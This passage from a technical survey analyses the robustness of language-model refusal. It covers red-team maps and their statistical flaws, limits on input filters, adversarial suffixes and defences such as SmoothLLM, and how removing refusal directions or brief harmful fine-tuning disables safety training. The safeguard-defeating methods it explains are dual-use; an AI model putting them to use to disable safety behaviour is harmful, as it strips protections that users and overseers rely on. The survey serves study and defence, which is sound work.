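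The same effect would exaggerate differences between newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one-shot persuasion succeeded in 7.63 percent of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.42 percent against Fable 5. If each cell received 38 attempts and failures were spread evenly, 95 percent of cells would contain at least one failure for Fable 5.1, compared with 15 percent for Fable 5. Fable 5.1's map would look almost entirely vulnerable, although the model resisted more than nine attempts in ten.

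Keeping the worst answer also favours lucky results. Flageat and Cully (*Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, 2023) explain that when scores vary between runs, this kind of search fills its map mostly with items that did unusually well once. Munshi and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.7. At that temperature, Larsen found that 11 to 20 percent of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received mixed labels over five tries. Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe answers, that alone would mark about 32 percent of cells as failures.

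The usual remedy is to rerun every stored prompt many times and redraw the map from the results. Rerunning Llama's 370 failing prompts 20 times each would take 7,400 queries, about half the original budget. This would remove prompts that failed only by chance, but it would not show how many of the other prompts in each cell fail.

### Coordinates and blank cells

GPT-5-Mini assigned each prompt's coordinates by scoring it, so errors in the scores would put prompts in the wrong cells. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls a map with this problem an "illusory archive" and corrects it by averaging repeated measurements of each item's position. The axes also don't measure the subject of a request, so even with perfect scores, a block of failing cells would not show that small edits can turn one prompt in it into another.

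Rounding could also create false structure, because language models often give round numbers when asked for a score. This could explain the abrupt changes that Munshi and colleagues noticed at certain levels of claimed authority, which they suggest arise because models recognise authority at distinct thresholds. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so if GPT-5-Mini gave only multiples of 0.05, no prompt could land in the authority rows centred on 0.18, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78. The channels in Llama's map are at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of those rows. Some scores must have been finer, because multiples of 0.05 can reach only 441 cells and the GPT-5-Mini map has 452. Still, the channels may reflect a shortage of prompts instead of a change in the model's behaviour.

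A larger gap is that the search left 231 cells unexplored for Llama and 398 for GPT-OSS-20B, and these could be safe or unsafe. Known failures cover 59 percent of the whole grid for Llama and 23 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The settings also include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05, which Munshi and colleagues do not explain. If it kept prompts with lower scores out of empty cells, some cells with only harmless answers would appear unexplored, which would inflate the share of explored cells that fail.

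That share also depends on the search method. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, a different automated search explored 395 cells and found failures in 73 of them, or 18.5 percent instead of 64.3 percent. The comparison table also contains at least one error, since it lists 173 failing cells for a method that explored only 45.

### A maximum of exactly 0.50

Every search method that Munshi and colleagues tried on GPT-5-Mini, including random sampling, found a maximum score of exactly 0.50. One method found the same maximum on GPT-OSS-20B, although other methods found scores of up to 1.00 on that model. The scoring rule probably explains this. It gives equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their numerical ratings, so the score cannot exceed 0.50 if both judges vote "safe".

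If so, the ceiling is consistent with the judges never finding a GPT-5-Mini answer unsafe, which supports the main result. But the average of 0.47 would then be hard to interpret as moderate harm. If the ratings expressed the judges' confidence in their verdicts, a clear refusal would score close to 0.50, and an average of 0.47 would mean the judges were about 94 percent confident that the answers were safe. Munshi and colleagues do not describe the ratings in enough detail to settle this.

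A model that shows no failures in a test can still have some chance of failing. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, and none gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. When they added up the probabilities of the harmful continuations among the most likely ones, the result was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The evidence for GPT-5-Mini is stronger than a single greedy answer per request, because the search sampled thousands of answers, but it covers only the kinds of prompt that the searches produced.

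### Can a filter remove a failure region?

Munshi and colleagues also argue that a continuous input filter, which rewrites prompts before the model reads them, cannot remove a failure region whose scores are all well above the threshold. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full mathematics, with computer-checked proofs.

The argument limits how abruptly things can change. A harm score $f$ satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant $L$ if

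$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, d(x, y)$$

for every pair of prompts, so that moving a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $Ld$. A filter $D$ satisfies one with constant $K$ if it never makes two prompts more than $K$ times as far apart. The proof also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, that it contains scores both above and below the threshold $\tau$, and that the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

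Consider a sequence of safe prompts that gets ever closer to a point $z$ on the edge of the safe region, where the score is exactly $\tau$. The filter leaves each of them unchanged, so by continuity it must leave $z$ unchanged too. An unsafe prompt $x$ near $z$ must also stay near $z$, within $K\,d(x,z)$. Its score after filtering therefore satisfies

$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LK\, d(x, z).$$

This proves that no such filter can bring every score below the threshold. But the right-hand side is below $\tau$ for every unsafe prompt, so the inequality does not show that any of them stays unsafe.

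A stronger result uses $\ell$, the fastest rate at which the score changes along the filter's own moves. The filter moves $x$ by at most $(K+1)\,d(x,z)$, so $x$ stays unsafe if

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell (K+1)\, d(x, z).$$

Munshi and colleagues give the condition as $G > \ell(K+1)$, where the region's margin $G$ is its lowest score minus $\tau$. This margin is a difference in score, whereas the margin of a refused prompt is a distance. Their version omits the distance $d(x,z)$, so it compares a difference in score with a slope. Bhatt and colleagues instead require the score to rise steeply enough at the boundary.

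Even the corrected condition is hard to meet. If the filter moves prompts in the direction where the score changes fastest, $\ell$ equals $L$ and no prompt satisfies it. For example, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the harm score equal to the position and $\tau = 0.5$. A filter that leaves every $x$ up to 0.5 unchanged and sends every higher $x$ to $1 - x$ is continuous. It preserves all safe prompts and makes every unsafe prompt safe, and only the prompt at exactly 0.5 stays at the threshold. A continuous filter can therefore remove all of a failure region except its edge, however high the region's scores are.

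The experiments don't change this conclusion. Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger result on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a filter that moved prompts nearly perpendicular (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which harm fell fastest. The condition predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, but a developer would have no reason to build such a filter.

Munshi and colleagues tried three more realistic filters on Llama and found no violation of the first inequality. But with their estimates of $L = 6.75$ and $K$ between 13 and 23, its right-hand side falls below zero within 0.006 of the safe region, about a seventh of a cell's width. No score can be lower than zero, so the inequality could hardly have been violated. After the most effective filter, which rewrote prompts according to written principles, 91.5 percent of explored cells still failed, but the search explored about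 117 cells instead of 394. Of the cells that had failed before, 27.3 percent were still failing. Many of the others were blank on the new map, so the map doesn't show whether the filter made them safe.

The proof also doesn't apply to text because edits come in whole steps, so no sequence of distinct prompts can keep getting closer to a boundary. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous function can pass through any finite set of observed scores, but the boundary point it implies may not correspond to any text. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang argue that smoothness is doubtful even for the vectors that represent tokens. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a filter that preserves safe prompts and makes all others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same result. This doesn't rule out blocking, which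 replaces every flagged prompt with the same refusal.

Blocking is discontinuous because two nearly identical prompts on opposite sides of the boundary get very different treatment. Bhatt and colleagues exclude it from their theorem, along with output filters and changes to the model's training. In their tests, a filter that could jump up to eight grid steps removed all 66 failing cells from the GPT-3.5 Turbo map. That filter used the harm scores, but a real one has to recognise harmful prompts before the model answers, and the theorem doesn't limit how accurately it can do so.

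## Why a broad basin can have a nearby edge

A model can keep refusing across thousands of random changes to a prompt, yet stop refusing after one small, well-chosen change. Random tests estimate how often a change ends the refusal, averaged over directions, while a worst-case search looks for the shortest change that ends it. Both results can be right for the same prompt, and they can differ more as the number of directions grows.

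### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose a prompt's embedding is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the boundary of its refusal basin is flat and lies at distance $m$. The shortest path to the boundary follows the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to it. A random step of length $r$ along a unit vector $u$ moves the point only $r\,(u \cdot n)$ closer to the boundary.

The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of $u \cdot n$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a random step typically moves the point about $r/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary or away from it. To have a reasonable chance of crossing, the step needs a length of about

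$$r \approx m\sqrt{d}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, that is 64 times the shortest distance. In high dimensions, the chance of crossing is about $\Phi(-m\sqrt{d}/r)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

| Length of random step | Chance of crossing, $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|
| $10m$ | 1 in 13 billion |
| $20m$ | 0.07% |
| $32m$ | 2.3% |
| $64m$ | 16% |
| $640m$ | 46% |

The chance never reaches 50 percent, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

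This result comes from research on image classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established it for flat boundaries, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to gently curved ones in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They also showed that a partly random search, which picks the best direction within a random set of $s$ dimensions, needs a step of about $m\sqrt{d/s}$. With $s = 41$, or 1 percent of 4,096, the step falls from $64m$ to about $10m$. On four image networks, the average step was within 10 percent of this formula for sets as small as 1 percent of the dimensions. A search can therefore get fairly close to the shortest distance while using only a small fraction of the dimensions.

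The proof for curved boundaries covers a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions only if the boundary's radius of curvature is more than 20,000 times $m$. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested single random directions, which Fawzi and colleagues did not. In a typical task with small images, a targeted change made the network mislabel about 90 percent of test images. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. With random changes up to five times as long as the targeted one, only 2.6 percent of the images were mislabeled at least once. With changes up to ten times as long, 41 percent were.

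This supports the general argument but not the exact formula. Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of crossing a flat boundary. For the small images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the limit implies that 2,000 tries at ten times the shortest distance would change the label of at most 0.02 percent of images. The measured figure was 41 percent, so either the boundaries bend towards the images or the targeted attack missed the shortest routes.

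### What a clean random test can rule out

One can also run the argument backwards and estimate the distance to the boundary from the failure rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the formula for a flat boundary. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate carries a share $q$ of copies across, then

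$$m = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. In their example, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and there are 3,072 dimensions, so the noise has a typical length of 5.54. If 1 percent of noisy copies fail, the nearest failure is only 0.23 away. Several image networks roughly followed this formula at a 1 percent error rate.

Testing noisy copies of a prompt without finding a failure doesn't rule out a nearby boundary. After 10,000 copies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A flat boundary could then be as close as $3.4\sigma$. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of $64\sigma$, about 19 times that distance. A million copies without a failure would raise the minimum distance only to $4.5\sigma$. If the boundary isn't flat, there is no minimum distance, because a thin spike of failures could come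 arbitrarily close to the prompt with almost no effect on the failure rate.

When some noisy copies of an input fail, the failure rate limits how far a typical copy can be from a failure, whatever the boundary's shape. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian noise to show that if 1 percent of noisy copies fail, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $2.3\sigma$ of a failure. This limit doesn't apply to the original input, which could be further from any failure.

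Refusal complicates this because its height is a probability. Under Biroli's embedding noise, for example, Gemma typically had a low unsafe rate under every perturbation. If the boundary is set at 0.5, those random tests might never have crossed it, and the formula would turn occasional unsafe answers into a meaningless distance.

### From embeddings to text

The dimension $d$ is the number of values that the noise can change. If a prompt has 20 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 values, $d$ is 81,920 and the factor is 286. Few points in the embedding space match any text, so the factor can't be used to calculate exactly how many edits separate a prompt from its nearest escape.

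Random tests of text can also miss a nearby edge that a search would find. Suppose a request has 20 words and each has 50 possible replacements, which makes 1,000 single-word changes. If exactly one of them ends the refusal, 100 different random changes will include it 10 percent of the time. If ending the refusal takes one particular pair of changes, there are 475,000 possible pairs, and 100 random pairs will include the right one about 0.02 percent of the time, so a test of that size would almost certainly miss an edge two edits away. Heverin's 25 rewordings per prompt were an even smaller sample, so the prompts where none escaped refusal may not have had wide margins.

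### Optimised prompts are fragile too

Prompts that defeat a model's safety training can be as sensitive to small changes as the refusals they overcome. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters, found by automated search, that get a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They randomly changed 5 to 20 percent of the characters in suffixes that worked against Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models. At nearly every level, this cut the success rate by at least half. With 10 percent of characters changed, the rate fell below 1 percent for at least one kind of change, although the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which.

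The drop to under 1 percent suggests that these prompts sit in narrow pockets, with refusal on most sides. If a prompt were just past a flat boundary, a random change would restore refusal at most half the time, because half of all directions would lead further into the failure region. Part of the reason for the drop may be that random changes to a suffix turn it into ordinary gibberish, leaving a harmful request that the model would refuse anyway.

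Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly the effect disappears. For scattered changes to suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after $k$ changed characters as

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

This success rate starts at about 30 percent and falls to 4 percent after six character changes and 2 percent after ten. The last term implies that 1.3 percent of attempts succeed however many characters change. They also describe prompts that an attack model writes in ordinary language as more robust than suffixes, which makes sense if the effect of those prompts depends more on meaning than on exact characters.

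### Defences that add random changes

SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. If each copy has a chance $\alpha$ of getting a safe answer, the defence succeeds with probability

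$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With 11 copies, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 gives a 98.8 percent chance of a safe answer, while an $\alpha$ of 0.4 gives 24.7 percent, which is worse than using a single copy. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proves that such defences reach any chosen success rate once $\alpha$ is high enough, and that more copies lower the $\alpha$ required. With a simple majority vote, however, no number of copies can make up for an $\alpha$ below one half.

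Robey and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ by assuming that a suffix always fails once $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume instead that it fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and they estimate $\varepsilon$ from the fitted curve. That curve averages over many prompts, but each vote is taken over altered copies of a single prompt. Suppose 5 percent of altered copies succeed. Voting removes nearly all of these successes if every prompt has a 5 percent chance, but none of them if 5 percent of the prompts survive any change. Failures clustered by prompt when Heverin reworded requests, so a guarantee should use the $\alpha$ of the prompts most likely to survive changes.

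*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Pin-Yu Chen, 2026) describes a related defence called Gradient Cuff, a detector that adds random noise to a prompt's embeddings and records how often the model still answers. For 100 ordinary harmless prompts, Vicuna's average answer rate stayed close to 1 as the noise grew. For 100 harmful prompts with optimised suffixes, the rate was high without noise but fell quickly as noise was added. The detector flags a prompt if the model refuses it more than half the time, or if a small amount of noise changes the answer rate too sharply.

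In tests with six kinds of attack on Vicuna, Gradient Cuff greatly reduced the attacks' success rate with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. A version of smoothing that rewords the prompt reduced that rate further but cut the quality score by more than half. The harmless prompts in the noise experiment came from a public chatbot site, so most were probably far from any refusal boundary. Harmless prompts with alarming wording, like those in XSTest, could react to noise much as the optimised prompts did, and the detector would then block them.

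Both defences depend on existing searches finding fragile prompts. An attacker who knows about a defence can look for prompts that survive its random changes. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted adaptive versions of one suffix search, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against adversarial prompts. A defence's high success rate against fixed prompts is therefore weak evidence that it will stop prompts designed to defeat it.

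### Broad basins in the weights

The same disagreement between random and worst-case tests appears when researchers change a model's weights instead of the prompts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open models in random directions. They scaled the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a step of $a = 0.1$ is a tenth as long as the weights. After every step, they gave the altered model 80 harmful prompts and counted the answers without refusal keywords.

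Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to a model's weights barely affected its safety. Beyond a certain distance, the models abruptly stopped refusing, although they still wrote fluently. The researchers call the safe region a "safety basin".

They summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE,

$$\text{VISAGE} = E\big[\,S_{\max} - S(a)\,\big], \qquad S(a) < S_{\max},$$

where $S(a)$ is the percentage of harmful prompts the model answers after a step of $a$, and $S_{\max}$ is 100. The average runs over steps between −0.5 and 0.5 in three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Llama 2 7B scored 85.3. Vicuna 7B scored 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another.

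The condition $S(a) < S_{\max}$ makes the score hard to interpret because, read literally, it excludes every altered model that answers all 80 prompts. A basin with perfect safety inside and none outside would then score 100 however narrow it was. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

VISAGE also averages over random directions, but training does not move weights at random. After further training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 went from answering 0.2 percent of 520 harmful prompts to 85.2 percent, and Vicuna went from 2.5 to 89.2 percent, so a broad basin gave neither model much protection. Llama 2 had the higher VISAGE score and the lower final rate, but a four-point gap between two models is little evidence that the score predicts this kind of damage.

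Slightly changing the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna also made them much less likely to answer optimised prompts. However, the Llama 2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model.

### Most directions and the worst one

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random and worst-case changes to the weights. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. When the weights moved in random directions, the scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. At one noise level, a statistical test gave 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions had no effect on the safety of Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models had larger basins, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice the size of Qwen2.5-7B's.

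The researchers then used an optimiser to find the most damaging direction. In that direction, every score fell to its lowest value at the smallest step they plotted. Training on harmful examples moved the model partly in such a direction, since safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

With 7 billion weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 84,000. If the boundary were flat and random steps typically reached it after moving a tenth of the length of the weight vector, the shortest route would be about a millionth of the vector's length. But the boundary of these basins is probably not flat, because random directions gave nearly identical results. With a flat boundary, the distances would vary widely and half of all directions would never reach it.

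A basin that curves upwards on all sides fits better. Suppose that moving the weights by $x_i$ in direction $i$ causes damage of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i x_i^2$, and that safety fails when the total damage reaches some limit. If many directions contribute, a random step of length $r$ almost always causes damage close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\lambda r^2$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the $\lambda_i$. A step of the same length in the worst direction causes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} r^2$. The nearest edge is therefore closer than the typical one by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\bar\lambda}$. If the worst direction is 10,000 times as sensitive as the average, the factor is 100. If a single direction causes all the damage, the factor is $\sqrt{d}$ again.

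The flat floor of a basin may partly reflect how researchers score the answers. Under greedy decoding, a model keeps refusing until another opening becomes more probable, so its preference for refusal can weaken a lot before the score changes. When Chen and colleagues used token probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. They argue that the basins are more than a threshold effect, because inside them the models often reworded their answers while still getting them right. Even so, researchers can't tell from a flat refusal score whether the edge is near.

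Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that any further training can do. Let $p$ be the average safety score of copies of a model whose weights contain random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After training moves the weights by a distance $D$, the average score of the noisy copies is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - D/\sigma\big).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 when $D$ reaches $1.28\sigma$. For 7 billion weights, the noise has a length of about $84{,}000\sigma$, so the guarantee covers a distance about 65,000 times shorter than the random changes the model withstands. The guarantee also applies only to the average of the noisy copies, not to the model a developer would normally release. The theorem is therefore compatible with a sudden collapse in the worst direction. The published value of $\sigma$ for Qwen2.5-7B is uncertain, since it is 0.003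 in the main text and 0.03 in an appendix.

They extend the argument to prompts by treating a replaced token as an equivalent change to the model's first layer. By their account, only a small fraction of replacements are slight enough to have a negligible effect, and the argument fails for edits that change how a prompt splits into tokens. They call the result a heuristic, so a broad basin in the weights does not guarantee that the model will refuse many rewordings of a prompt.

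### A smooth walk with an edge at every step

A random walk over prompts, like random noise, can miss a nearby edge. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of prompts, every prompt has 1,000 neighbours, each one edit away, and each refused prompt has exactly one neighbour that the model answers. Because being neighbours is mutual, answered prompts must have an average of nine refused neighbours. A random edit then ends a refusal with probability 0.001 and restores one with probability 0.009, so the random-walk autocorrelation after one edit is $1 - 0.001 - 0.009 = 0.99$, even though every refused prompt is one edit from an answered one.

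By that measure the landscape is very smooth. Its correlation length is about 100 edits, and a walk makes an average of 1,000 edits before a refusal ends, yet every refused prompt has a margin of one edit. The walk correctly measures average fragility, which limits how often undirected rewording will succeed. But it would give the same autocorrelation if the answered prompts formed a few large patches far from most refused prompts. Telling these cases apart requires a search around individual prompts. The margin is no larger than the distance to any escape the search finds, but finding none doesn't show that the margin is wide, because the search may have been too weak.

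## The directions inside the model that carry refusal

Rewording a prompt can end a refusal only by changing the model's internal activations. If a model uses 4,096 numbers for each token, its activations at any layer are points in a 4,096-dimensional space. Harmful and harmless prompts differ along certain directions in this space, and researchers can switch refusal off or on by changing the activations along just one of them. This result concerns people who can edit activations, not those who can only write prompts, so it doesn't prove that safety training is shallow in every sense, though people sometimes take it that way.

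### Subtracting two averages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations $h(x)$ at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

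$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h(x).$$

This gives one candidate direction for every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues picked the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal on a separate set of harmful prompts. Adding the direction also had to make the model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might work simply by stopping the model from writing "I", the first word of many refusals.

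Adding the direction means replacing $h$ with $h + r$ at one layer. Removing it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

The number $\hat r \cdot h$ is the activation's component along the direction. The researchers removed this component at every layer and token so that later layers could not restore it.

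Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Two harmful prompts have activations $(5, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, and two harmless ones have $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The averages are $(4, 3)$ and $(0, 0)$, so $r = (4, 3)$, its length is 5, and $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$. The harmful prompt at $(5, 2)$ has a projection of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 5.2$. Removing the direction subtracts $5.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (4.16, 3.12)$ and leaves $(0.84, -1.12)$, which is close to the harmless prompt at $(1, -1)$. Adding $r$ to that harmless prompt moves it to $(5, 2)$, the harmful prompt's original position. If the model refuses whenever the projection is above 2.5, it stops refusing the harmful prompt after the removal and starts refusing the harmless one after the addition.

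The 13 real models behaved much like this. Without changes, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusal in every model. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous and declined to answer.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how often six of the models gave harmful answers to 159 requests from the HarmBench test suite after an equivalent permanent change to their weights.

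| Model | Harmful answers, unaltered | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt, the 70B model gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of requests even after the refusal direction was removed, so some of its protection must have come from something other than that direction.

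Removing the refusal direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern topics that models tend to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues show that one well-chosen direction is enough to control most refusals in these models. The paper's title calls it a "single" direction, but the experiments do not rule out others that would work as well. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

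Subtracting averages also may not give the direction that best separates the two groups. Suppose a larger sample in the two-dimensional example has the same averages, but each group has a standard deviation of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The averages are then only 1.5 standard deviations apart along $r$. Dividing each coordinate of $r$ by the groups' variance along that coordinate gives the best separating direction, $(0.25, 3)$, along which the averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart. The two directions differ by 48 degrees.

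*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports two estimates of the direction separating refusals from wrong answers. The difference between the two groups' average activations had 96 percent of its length in the plane where the activations varied most, while the direction fitted by a classifier had only 47 percent. The angle between two published refusal directions may therefore partly reflect how the researchers estimated them.

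### Harmfulness and refusal

We cannot tell whether the direction stands for harm or for refusal by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, because harm and refusal always occur together in these prompts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by collecting harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They then checked whether the activations for these instructions resembled those for refused harmful instructions or those for answered harmless ones.

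At the last token of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests, so they reflected harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they resembled the activations for harmless requests that the model answered, so they reflected what the model was about to do. Subtracting average activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between these directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. The directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, but they are probably related, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

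Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question that asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

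The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because adding the direction might have had no effect. Harmful requests are more informative. The model normally answered "Certainly" to these, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, even when those words give the wrong answer.

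Rewording a harmful request can therefore get it past refusal either by making it look harmless to the model or by weakening refusal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Zhao and colleagues found the second pattern in some adversarial prompts and built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal directly. Among harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 by persuasion, the detector caught 75 percent, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8 percent. Qwen2's activations usually still marked these requests as harmful when it answered them. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, and that adversarial prompts suppress both before the answer begins.

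*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that the safety-refusal direction in two models was also largely separate from a ten-dimensional set of directions that mark a question as having no answer. At least 96 percent of the refusal direction, measured by squared length, lay outside that set. The two are not independent, though, because the overlap was still roughly ten times what a random direction would have.

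### Several directions for the same refusals

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions that affect refusal of harmful requests, using optimisation instead of subtracting averages. A direction counted if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it ended refusals of harmful prompts without changing the answers to harmless ones. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, removing the optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40 percent less than removing the difference of averages did, so part of that earlier side effect came from an imprecise estimate.

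They then searched for whole sets of directions that all had this effect. Each set is a cone, made of every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, apart from zero. In two dimensions, with $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction weakens refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models.

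A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because later layers can mix directions that are perpendicular at the layer where researchers measure them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference of averages, activations in later layers also lost part of their component along the difference of averages. Removing the difference of averages likewise reduced the component along the perpendicular direction.

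They therefore used a stricter test they call representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately passed, and removing any one of them ended more refusals than removing a random direction. Each new direction was generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together ended more refusals, and removing four ended more than removing the original difference of averages.

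That is fairly good evidence for several partly separate routes to refusal. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised for example answers they had generated with the difference-of-averages direction. All the directions they found therefore reproduce the effects of that one, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The number of directions also depends on what they are used for. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest number that can reliably cause and suppress refusal, beyond which adding more brings little improvement. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough. Three statistical methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. This is compatible with a cone, because a model can have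 many directions that control refusal even if any one of them is enough.

Wang and colleagues found, however, that even five directions did not reliably control refusals of harmless requests that came with an instruction to refuse everything. In the Qwen model, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent, so the test could not show how many would be enough.

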